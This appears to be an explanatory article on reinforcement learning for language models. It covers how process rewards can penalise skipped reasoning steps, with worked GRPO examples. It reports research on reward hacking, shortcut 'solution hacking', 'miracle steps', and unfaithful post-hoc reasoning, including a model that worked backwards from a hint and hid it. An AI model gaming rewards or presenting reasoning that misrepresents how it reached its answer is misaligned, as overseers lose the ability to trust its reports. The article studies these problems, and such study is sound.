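# Process rewards that penalise skipped steps in reinforcement learning for language models

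## How reinforcement learning rewards a language model's reasoning

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Usually the score depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer reached by skipping steps scores as high as one worked out in full. A process reward also scores the reasoning, plan or actions that led to the answer. Some process rewards lower the score when the model leaves out a step that the solution needs or that its own plan included.

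A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. On problems in mathematics, programming or logic, current models usually write out some working, called the chain of thought or stated reasoning, before they give an answer. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, including both the working and the answer. Because the picks are random, the same model can produce quite different rollouts from the same question, and reinforcement learning depends on this variety.

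Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe the training loop in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The loop samples responses to a question, scores each one, then adjusts the model's parameters to favour the responses that scored higher. If only complete success is rewarded, the loop cannot reinforce anything the model never writes. To show this, they trained several models to produce an exact film quotation and gave a reward only when the whole quotation appeared. A model with 7 billion parameters that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation learned it after some forty updates without progress, but a model with 1.7 billion parameters that began at about 0.5% never did. The same process can reinforce a habit of skipping steps if the habit appears in some responses and those responses score well.

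### Scoring the answer

In a typical school word problem, 12 boxes hold 8 pens each, 15 of the pens are faulty, and the rest are shared equally among 9 schools. How many pens does each school get? The solution takes three steps: 12 × 8 = 96 pens in total, 96 − 15 = 81 working pens, and 81 ÷ 9 = 9 pens per school. Suppose a model in training produces four rollouts, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if its answer is 9 and 0 otherwise. A reward like this, which depends only on the final answer or result, is called an outcome reward.

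| Rollout | Working | Answer | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 15 = 81; 81 ÷ 9 = 9 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 12 × 8 = 96, "so the answer is 9" | 9 | 1 |
| C | 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 15 = 72; 72 ÷ 9 = 8 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 15 = 71; 71 ÷ 9 ≈ 7.9 | 9 | 1 |

Rollout C makes one mistake in otherwise correct reasoning and gets no reward. Rollout B skips the subtraction and the division, and rollout D ends with an answer that contradicts its own arithmetic, yet both get full reward. The correct answer happens to equal the number of schools, which is the last number in the question, so a model that simply copied that number would get the same reward as rollout A.

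Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). Earlier methods for training chatbots used a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how good a response is. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that gives a fixed reward if it verifies that the answer is correct and no reward otherwise. In mathematics, the program typically looks for the answer in an agreed place, such as a box at the end, and compares it with the known solution. In programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests.

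Small choices in the checking program can change what a model learns. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with a checker that accepted the last number in the text whenever it found no boxed answer. The models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A stricter checker removed this drift without lowering accuracy.

### From scores to changes in the model

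Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a widely used way of turning such scores into changes to the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method on which it builds, proximal policy optimisation, typically needs a second network about as large as the model itself to predict how well an attempt will go. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of rollouts on the same question and uses their average score as the prediction. The advantage of a rollout measures how much better or worse than its group it scored:

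Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of rollout i, and the mean and the standard deviation run over the whole group. For the four rollouts about pens the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. The standard deviation, in the form that *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) writes out, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which comes to about 0.43. Rollouts A, B and D therefore get 0.25 / 0.43, or about +0.58, and C gets −0.75 / 0.43, or about −1.73. (Dividing by one less than the size of the group, as some formulas for the standard deviation do, would give +0.5 and −1.5 and leave the order unchanged.)

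The advantage then acts on every token in the rollout. In the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert describes the update as the product of two factors. The first is the direction to move the parameters to make a given token more likely, and the second is a number for how good the attempt was. A positive number makes the token more likely in that context, a negative number makes it less likely, and zero, as *DRACO* (2026) adds, leaves its probability unchanged. Under an outcome reward, GRPO normally uses one number for the whole rollout, so all the tokens share the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive this from the basic theory of such updates in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They point out that if a single step in the middle of a solution produces the correct answer, the preamble and filler around it receive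 the same reinforcement.

So B and D get the same advantage as A, +0.58. B skips two calculations and writes "so the answer is 9", and those words get the same +0.58 as the correct subtraction in A. The false subtraction in D gets it too. In C, the multiplication is correct but gets −1.73. Singh and colleagues also describe this case, in which a solution starts well but makes a mistake late, and its correct steps are penalised along with the wrong one.

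The advantages in a group always sum to zero. If all four rollouts open with identical tokens for 12 × 8 = 96, the three advantages of +0.58 and the one of −1.73 cancel, and the update leaves the shared opening unchanged. The update takes effect where the rollouts differ, and there it favours A, B and D over C but does not favour A over B or D. The cancellation is exact only when every token has equal weight, but the objective in *DeepSeekMath* divides each rollout's total by its number of tokens. The same positive advantage then reinforces each token of a short rollout more than each token of a long one, so training may even favour B, the shortest of the four.

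When every rollout in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the group doesn't change the model. So if a model skips steps on an easy problem but always gets it right, training on that problem won't correct the habit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when nearly all the scores in a group are the same, their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it makes the advantages larger. If only one of sixteen rollouts fails, its advantage is about −3.87.

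Training consists of many small updates. For the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts on each of 32 questions at every step and ran 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how much one update can gain from changing the probability of what the model wrote, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy.

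### Scoring the reasoning

A process reward depends on the reasoning, plan or actions that led to the result. Many such rewards come from a process reward model, which is trained to score each written reasoning step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an outcome reward model, which judges only final answers.

To build a process reward model, researchers need examples of good and bad steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They then trained a model to predict, at the end of each step, whether the step was correct. Its score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities for the steps, so three steps at 0.9 each give 0.73. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato,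 Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark only the first major mistake. They labelled every step before it correct and every step from there on incorrect. Under that rule, the division in rollout C counts as wrong because it builds on a wrong subtraction, even though 72 ÷ 9 is 8.

Developers can also score steps without training a judge. Singh and colleagues cut each rollout at five points, had the model write several continuations from each cut, and measured the fraction that reached the correct answer. They scored the text between consecutive cuts by the change in that fraction. In rollout C, most continuations from "12 × 8 = 96" would probably reach 9 and few from "96 − 15 = 72" would, so the faulty subtraction would get a negative score. If a step has a formal structure, a program may be able to check it directly. The essential distinction, according to *Program Learning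 with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), is that a process reward model predicts whether a step is right, while a programmatic check establishes whether the step satisfies a stated rule.

Step scores allow tokens in the same rollout to have different advantages. The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* standardises all the step scores in a group together, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the standardised scores for its own step and the steps after it. A low score for the subtraction in C would lower the advantages of the tokens in that subtraction and in the multiplication before it, but not those in the division that follows. Singh and colleagues instead keep the shared advantage and add a correction for each token, which is positive if the token's step seems to have raised the chance of success and negative if it seems to have lowered it.

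### From the first comparisons to DeepSeek-R1

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, made the first comprehensive comparison of training on final answers and training on worked steps, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems. The two approaches led to similar shares of wrong answers, but the quality of the working differed. Among solutions with the right answer, human raters found a faulty step in 12.4% for a model that saw five worked examples and otherwise learned from final answers. The figure was 3.8% for a model that learned from human-written solutions and a process reward model, though the raters disagreed often enough to make both numbers rough. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected about 800,000 step labels on harder competition problems. Their process reward model picked out correct solutions more reliably than an outcome reward model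 did, and reached 78.2% on a test set. They used it only to choose among finished solutions and did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote them. *DeepSeekMath* added step scores to GRPO in 2024 and reported better results with them than with outcome scores on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. In January 2025 DeepSeek succeeded without step scores. It rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, and the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called the resulting model "quite influential" among AI researchers.

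R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language when training the final R1 model. Like the reward for tags, this one depends on the form of the reasoning, not on whether the steps are right or complete. R1 is also a very large model, with 671 billion parameters in total. In early trials, models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME, although a different 7-billion-parameter model reached 22.3% in a later run. What worked for R1 may therefore not work for the models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on which researchers have tried most penalties for skipped steps.

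DeepSeek had also tried a process reward model and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts, while cautioning that the failure did not prove the approach unworkable. The company gave three reasons for the difficulty. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Finally, a learned judge can lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to produce text that scores well without being any better, and retraining the judge to keep up takes computing time and complicates the rest of the training. Reward hacking is a concern mainly with learned judges, and a programmatic check avoids part of it. The difficulty of defining a step applies to both, because penalising rollout B for its two missing calculations requires some account of which steps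 should have been there.

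## What counts as a skipped step

A skipped step is one that the solution needs, or that the model planned, but that the model did not carry out in its text or actions. In the problem about pens, rollout B jumps from 12 × 8 = 96 to the answer and skips two steps, the subtraction and the division.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) formally defines such a jump as a "thought leap". The chain of thought is a sequence s₀, s₁, ..., sₙ, where s₀ is the question. A completeness function V takes two neighbouring steps and returns true if the move between them is detailed enough and logically sound. A leap exists wherever V(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) is false. The missing steps are a sequence that fits between sₖ and sₖ₊₁ and makes V true for every move. In rollout B, that sequence is 96 − 15 = 81 followed by 81 ÷ 9 = 9. The definition does not specify how much detail is enough, which depends on the problem and the reader.

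### Four ways to leave a step out

A model can state a correct result with no derivation, as in rollout B. It can derive a result but omit a check or justification that the derivation relies on, for example by dividing both sides of an equation by x without showing that x is not zero. It can state a plan but leave out one of its items when carrying it out. It can also write only an answer, with no reasoning.

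Some of these omissions are easier to see than others. A leap leaves a visible gap between two lines, but a missing check may not. One of the grading prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) therefore lists such omissions, including missing cases and theorems applied without verifying their conditions. A missing item that the plan promised is easier to identify, because the plan lists what should follow. A response that contains only an answer has no reasoning to assess. *Not What You Meant* (2026), which tests models on logic questions, excludes such responses when it calculates how often derivations are sound.

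### Missing, wrong and unsupported steps

A reader can repair a missing step, but not a wrong one, by adding true lines to the solution. Rollout B needs two such lines. Adding lines can't repair rollout C, because it contains the false equation 96 − 15 = 72. An unsupported step is one that the model wrote but that neither the question nor the earlier lines support. A claim that each school already had two pens would be an example.

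Missing derivations and unsupported claims can overlap, since a missing derivation leaves the next claim without visible support. If the claim follows from the earlier steps, the derivation is missing and the model could have supplied it. Adding more working will not help if the claim does not follow.

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) draws a related distinction. A response is locally sound if the evidence supports its reasoning, and globally sufficient if the reasoning addresses the question and establishes the submitted answer. The one calculation in rollout B is correct, but it does not establish that the answer is 9. A judge that only checks whether each written calculation is correct would find no error in the rollout.

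Studies that count false steps can miss skipped ones. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across many subjects. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step, but in 22 of those the falsehood did not undermine the answer because it was a side remark, a line of thought that the model repaired or abandoned, or a slip too small to affect the conclusion. In one of the other two, the question asked whether a resonance frequency on a violin went up or down. The model argued that an amplitude went down, and the frequency happened to go down as well.

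Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted derivation as an error if the only fault was incomplete justification, so the figure of 24 is weak evidence of how often these models skip steps. Even false steps were hard to locate. Two independent reviews, one by physicists and one by language models, agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79.3% of cases. When both named a step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time.

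### Correct answers from unsound reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified the ways a model reaches a correct answer through unsound reasoning. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on an outcome reward and collected four solutions to each of 170 mathematics problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the categories. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then reviewed the solutions. They discarded five problems they could not judge and found six types of unsound reasoning.

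| Type | What the model does | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Applies an operation without checking that it is allowed | Divides by x without checking that x ≠ 0; the true solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Infers a general rule from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2, 3 and concludes that n² + n is always even | 21 |
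| Miracle steps | Writes a correct expression after disconnected or invalid steps | After some confused working, suddenly writes x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Adds an unproved assumption that happens to hold | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that does not affect the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

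The counts add up to 131, and one solution can have several of these faults. Neglected preconditions, overgeneralisation and unverified assumptions all involve a missing check or justification. Together with miracle steps, they make up 94 of the 131, or 72%, so omissions were more common in this sample than errors that happened to do no harm. However, some miracle steps also involve a false calculation. In an example that Mang and colleagues use to define the type, a wrong equation gives x = −827 and the next line gives the correct value, x = 73. This resembles the mismatch in rollout D, whereas rollout B jumps ahead without a false calculation first.

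One solution contains three of the faults. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a certain equation. After two simple guesses fail, the model writes down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, with no derivation. It tests the pair only at n = 1 and declares it a solution for every n. It then tries to show that there is no other solution, but miscalculates f(f(n)) as n². The guess would have been harmless if the model had substituted the pair into the equation for a general n, which would have proved that it works. The solution also lacks a valid proof that no other pair works.

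### Does the model already know the answer?

To find out how a model can be right after such a derivation, Mang and colleagues made it answer without reasoning. They used beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers in parallel, and collected the 64 best candidates for each problem. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, and for 63% of problems with the other types of unsound reasoning.

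Mang and colleagues think memorisation is a likely contributor, meaning that the model saw some problems with their answers during its initial training on text and recalls the answers without being able to rebuild the derivations. They reach this view partly by ruling out other explanations. The problems are too hard to solve at a glance, since the model succeeds in fewer than 20% of single attempts on competition problems even when it reasons. The answers are also hard to guess. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. Many answers in another benchmark, OlympiadBench, are formulas or functions, yet the model recalled them about as often.

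The elimination is weakest for informed estimation, in which a model uses clues in the question to narrow down the answer. Mang and colleagues reply that the candidates span wide ranges specific to each problem. But one of the AIME problems asks how many whole numbers up to 2024 have a certain property, so simple fractions of 2024 are natural estimates. The answer is 809, which is close to two fifths of 2024, and their list for the problem also includes 506, 1012 and 1518, which are a quarter, a half and three quarters of it. A model could arrive at such a list without having memorised anything.

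Mang and colleagues call the link between miracle steps and memorisation correlational rather than causal, because simplicity, guessing and estimation may also contribute. Their experiment did not vary what the model had memorised. A more direct test would compare the results with those on problems written after the model's training data was collected.

### How often leading models do this

The same team tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions, chosen because the 4-billion-parameter model had answered each correctly at least once in 32 attempts but never with sound reasoning. Human annotators found unsound reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 (13.8%), 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro (29.6%), 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet (42.3%) and 12 of 25 from o4-mini (48%). These questions invite shortcuts, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. A terse solution also doesn't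 show whether the model did the work without writing it down or never did it. The solutions from o4-mini were so terse that the annotators sometimes struggled to judge them, which may have raised its rate.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method*, by Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), counts a correct answer as "solution hacking" if the model used a shortcut, such as guessing or numerical search, at an essential step in place of the reasoning that the problem tests. By this measure, 8.2% to 44.1% of frontier models' correct answers were hacked, with 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 11.0% for Kimi-K3. The rate rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

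These rates come from an automatic judge that agreed with experts on about 75% of a set of 300 solutions. Ren and colleagues regard the rates as lower bounds because the judge caught only 61% of the hacks that the experts found. But the judge flagged 32.4% of the set, close to the experts' 35.2%, so about a third of the solutions it flagged must have been ones the experts had passed. The rate for any single model is therefore rough and could be too high or too low.

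To answer one type of question in *Not What You Meant* by sound reasoning, a model must notice one decisive fact, but simpler reasoning can also reach the correct answer by accident. Nearly all the correct answers from frontier models stated the fact. Among smaller models, only 1 of 23 correct answers from a Qwen model did, and none of 25 from Llama 3. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested a model trained only on valid reasoning for grade-school problems. On problems that needed 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

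### Hard cases for the definition

Experts often leave out steps that they find trivial, which *Mind the Gap* describes as a source of gaps in the worked solutions that models learn from. In its experiments, deleting steps from such solutions before training lowered the resulting model's accuracy by up to 27.83%. The researchers also trained a model to find and fill gaps. Using it on one dataset raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for inserting steps at random places. Leaving out a step that an expert finds trivial can therefore make a model learn less well, although these experiments trained models to imitate written solutions and did not use reinforcement learning.

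Graders also need a standard for which steps a proof may omit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a language model graded one flawed proof 16 times under each of two prompts. The human grade was 1 out of 7. Under the first prompt, the model's average grade was 2.94, and a typical response called the missing justifications serious. Under a fuller prompt with a rubric, it gave 7 every time and described the same argument as "clear and valid". One remedy is to tell the model writing the solution in advance what it must include. The instructions in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) forbid skipping computations, and a solution that leaves out heavy algebra counts as incomplete even if it outlines the method.

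Recalling a fact does not always count as skipping a step. No one expects a model to derive 12 × 8 = 96 by repeated addition. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* allows a proof to cite a theorem if the theorem has a name and is famous enough to have something like a Wikipedia page. Ren and colleagues instead consider the fact's role in the solution. They allow a model to cite an established theorem as an input and apply it correctly, but not to assert a formula as "known" where the problem asks for its derivation. By that standard, a model may recall 96 but not 9 in the problem about pens.

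A model that merges several steps into one has not skipped them if it still carries out each one. For example, a model that writes (12 × 8 − 15) ÷ 9 = 9 has carried out three operations on one line, and a reader can check each of them, but a program that counts lines would find only one step. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reasoning Jury* that the common practice of starting a new step at every blank line can cut a derivation in half. A measure of coverage, the share of required steps that the model carried out, should therefore count operations or claims. If the model instead writes "after removing the faulty pens and sharing out the rest, each school gets 9", it has named the subtraction and the division but shown neither calculation, so under the definition above it has skipped both.

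Leaving out a redundant step does not count as skipping, because the solution did not need it, but a reward that counts correct steps will reward the model for including it. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a model rewarded for every sentence supported by the source text learned to write correct sentences that added no information. The paper's remedy is to penalise a correct sentence that is too similar to an earlier one. Some models repeat themselves without any such reward. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), 64 of 154 proofs by Mistral's Magistral model went round in cycles, compared with 1 of 114 by GPT-5.

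### Rewards for shorter reasoning

Long reasoning takes time and money, so developers also train models to write less. This conflicts with any reward for completeness. When Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with one that scores the whole solution, the solutions became longer. A reward for brevity can even remove the reasoning entirely. For example, the AdaptThink method trains a model to choose between reasoning first and answering at once, depending on the difficulty of the problem.

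The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty that grows with the total length, but such a penalty falls equally on essential and useless text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, spread the penalty according to how much each step contributes to the answer. They cut the reasoning into chunks of about 350 tokens and treat each chunk as a step. After each one, they measure how probable the model finds the correct answer:

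ℓₖ = (1 / |a*|) · log p(a* | question, s₁, ..., sₖ)

Here a* is the correct answer and |a*| is its length in tokens. The same measurement before any reasoning gives ℓ₀. A step earns a progress reward Δₖ only if it lifts ℓ above its previous highest value:

Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − max(ℓ₀, ..., ℓₖ₋₁))

The target length T is the median length of the correct rollouts in the group, so harder problems get longer targets. A rollout of length L > T receives a total penalty P = λ(L − T) / T, where λ sets the strength. Each step's share of P is proportional to exp(−gₖ / τ), where gₖ = ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁ is the step's gain and τ controls how unevenly the penalty is divided among the steps. Each step's reward is its progress reward minus its share of the penalty.

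Suppose a correct rollout has three steps and 1,050 tokens, and the target is 700 tokens. With λ = 1, the total penalty is 0.5. If the steps have gains of 1, 0 and 0.5 and τ is 1, their shares of the penalty are about 0.09, 0.25 and 0.15, so the step with no gain receives about half of the total. The method uses these step rewards only in rollouts with a correct answer, and adds the resulting advantage to the usual outcome advantage.

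On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method cut the average response from 9,988 tokens to 4,367 and raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from about 42% to 46.5%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it halved response length and raised accuracy from 57.8% to 59.5%. Most of the accuracy gain came from combining the outcome and step rewards, which reached 45.7% on the smaller model without a length penalty. Spreading the penalty evenly gave 46.3% at 5,499 tokens, so weighting it by contribution mainly shortened responses. A fixed penalty on every step cut responses to 2,930 tokens but reduced accuracy to 42.7%, with large losses on the hardest mathematics problems.

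Training can also shorten reasoning without penalising length directly. In *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, Yue, Dong and colleagues (2026) scored steps much as Singh and colleagues did, by the change in the share of correct answers from one cut to the next, but placed the cuts at words such as "so" and "wait". A step that makes no noticeable difference receives a discounted part of the next large change within a few steps, since progress may take several steps together. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 7,065 tokens per problem on the 2024 AIME instead of 12,605, with about the same accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, acting as judge, found ineffective steps in 126 of 500 solutions to another set of problems, down from 312.

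### Which steps are safe to drop

Li and colleagues tested their measure of contribution by deleting single steps from 570 correct solutions and letting the model continue from there. Deleting a step with a high Δₖ lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, deleting a random step by 5.5, and deleting one with a low Δₖ by 1.3. The measure therefore identifies steps that can be deleted with little effect on whether the model reaches the answer. Some deletions may have been harmless only because the model redid the missing step when it continued.

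A step may be needed to justify an answer even if the model can reach the answer without it. If the true solution is x = 2, checking that x is not zero before dividing by x doesn't change the answer and may earn no progress reward, but the division is unjustified without it. Memorised answers create a larger problem. The progress rewards in a rollout can total at most −ℓ₀, because the logarithm of a probability cannot exceed zero. If the model already gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.9 per token before it starts reasoning, a complete derivation can earn at most about 0.11 in total, before the method rescales the rewards within the group. At a starting probability of 0.01, the limit is about 4.6. A model that already knows the answer therefore gets little credit for deriving it, and the length penalty still applies. Short rollouts that jump to the correct answer can also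 lower the median length used as the target.

A more useful test of whether a solution still justifies its answer is what a reader would have to do to restore the missing step. A solution can leave out repetition and routine calculations that the neighbouring lines determine. It has to keep any step that rules out another possible answer. It also has to keep any step that the problem is meant to test, even if a reader could work it out. Readers differ in what they can restore. In the *Stress-Testing* study, 193 of 200 gaps in proofs could be filled, but some models declared more than 150 of those gaps unfillable. Going straight from 96 to 9 would be a reasonable abbreviation in the middle of an Olympiad proof with the other numbers in plain view, but in the problem about pens it skips the subtraction and the division, which are two of the three things the pupil has to do.

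## What it means for stated reasoning to be faithful, and what answer-only reward does to it

A solution can contain every necessary step and still not show how the model reached its answer. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" when it accurately represents the model's internal process, but they also use the word for reasoning that is consistent with the question and with its own earlier steps. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that the second meaning is the most common. The choice of meaning affects results, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data.

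### Four properties under one name

Claims about faithfulness usually concern one of four properties. Reasoning is supported if the facts it starts from appear in the question or in other evidence available to the model. It is valid if each step follows from what came before. The answer depends on the reasoning if changing the reasoning would change the answer. The reasoning is sufficient if a reader can work out the answer from it alone.

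These four properties are separate. Each rollout in the table for the pen problem (12 boxes of 8 pens, with 15 faulty pens and the rest for 9 schools) lacks one of them and has the other three.

| Reasoning | Answer | How the model reached the answer | Missing property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 24 = 72; 72 ÷ 9 = 8 | 8 | From these lines | Support: the question gives 15 faulty pens, not 24 |
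| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 15 = 72; 72 ÷ 9 = 8 | 8 | From these lines | Validity: 96 − 15 is 81 |
| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 15 = 81; 81 ÷ 9 = 9 | 9 | Recalled 9 before writing anything | Dependence: the model would have answered 9 anyway |
| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 15 = 81 | 9 | From these lines and the number of schools | Sufficiency: without the question, a reader cannot know what to do with 81 |

The rollout that recalls 9 contains a correct derivation, but the model wrote it after settling on its answer. A model that did the work could have written the same text, so a reader can't distinguish the two cases from the text alone. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes changing a step that should affect the solution and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. If someone replaces 81 with 72 in the derivation and the model still answers 9, the derivation is weak evidence of how the model got there. Testing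 whether the derivation is valid requires different checks, such as redoing the arithmetic.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind from earlier research. A model received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a multi-step derivation that passed through the value 0.8 and arrived at 4. An analysis of the model's internal computation showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

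The rollout with the false subtraction has the opposite fault, because it accurately records bad arithmetic. Barez and colleagues do not strictly require faithful reasoning to be valid, since a model can itself reason incorrectly. They do require it to be complete, meaning that the text discloses every factor critical to the answer. A model that takes its answer from a hint without mentioning the hint fails this requirement, even if its derivation looks good.

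The rollout that stops at 81 skips the division but would pass a validity check. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that even a step after a gap can be valid if it eventually follows from the question and the earlier steps. They class the gap as a failure of coherence, a criterion they consider more subjective than the others. For example, two research teams disagreed over whether the step "A part of something is present in that something" was necessary.

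### Evidence that models settle on answers early

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's final answer could be predicted before it had written any reasoning. They used five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token before the reasoning. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from those activations. The probe scored above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

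The exceptions were mostly on logical deduction, where the scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also helped most on this task. For instance, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. Models therefore seem to settle on an answer early when they can answer without reasoning, and to use the reasoning when they need it.

The directions the probes found also influence the answer. When Cox and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with "yes" or "no", models often switched answers, more often than after an equally large push in an unrelated direction. In one case, the push made a model call a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, and its reasoning included the false claim that Messi is a basketball player.

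Still, an early leaning does not prove that the reasoning has no effect. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations. When they inserted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time on the anachronism-spotting task. The models did not need their own reasoning for that task but still followed misleading reasoning, so removing reasoning and replacing it measure different kinds of dependence.

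Much larger models show a similar split between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. On easy questions that mostly require recall, they could read the final answer from the activations far earlier than a monitor could infer it from the written reasoning. On difficult multi-step questions, they found signs of genuine reasoning.

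### Causal Importance and Sufficiency of Reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned dependence and sufficiency into scores that a program can compute for each rollout. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), tracks how the probability of the answer changes as the model reads more of its reasoning. The program cuts the reasoning after its first k tokens, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability pₖ of the answer that the model originally gave. The probability after all T tokens is p_T. The score is an average over every possible cut:

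CIR = (1 / T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer and anything else, so the divergence takes a simple form:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q) / 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.1 after a short prefix and 0.9 after the full reasoning. The midpoint is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Both 0.1 and 0.9 have an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the prefix contributes 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the probability is already 0.9 after a prefix, that prefix contributes 0. If the probability stays at 0.1 for the first 60% of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is 0.6 × 0.53, or about 0.32. If the model had memorised the answer and gave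 it a probability of 0.9 throughout, CIR would be 0.

The paper does not state the base of its logarithms. With natural logarithms, the same prefix would contribute 0.37, so the published scores are more useful for comparing tasks than as absolute amounts.

For the second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), a program first deletes the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. Another model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments, then tries to recover the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Its instructions are to follow the reasoning and add no outside knowledge. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. Matching answers suggest that the question adds nothing the reasoning does not already contain.

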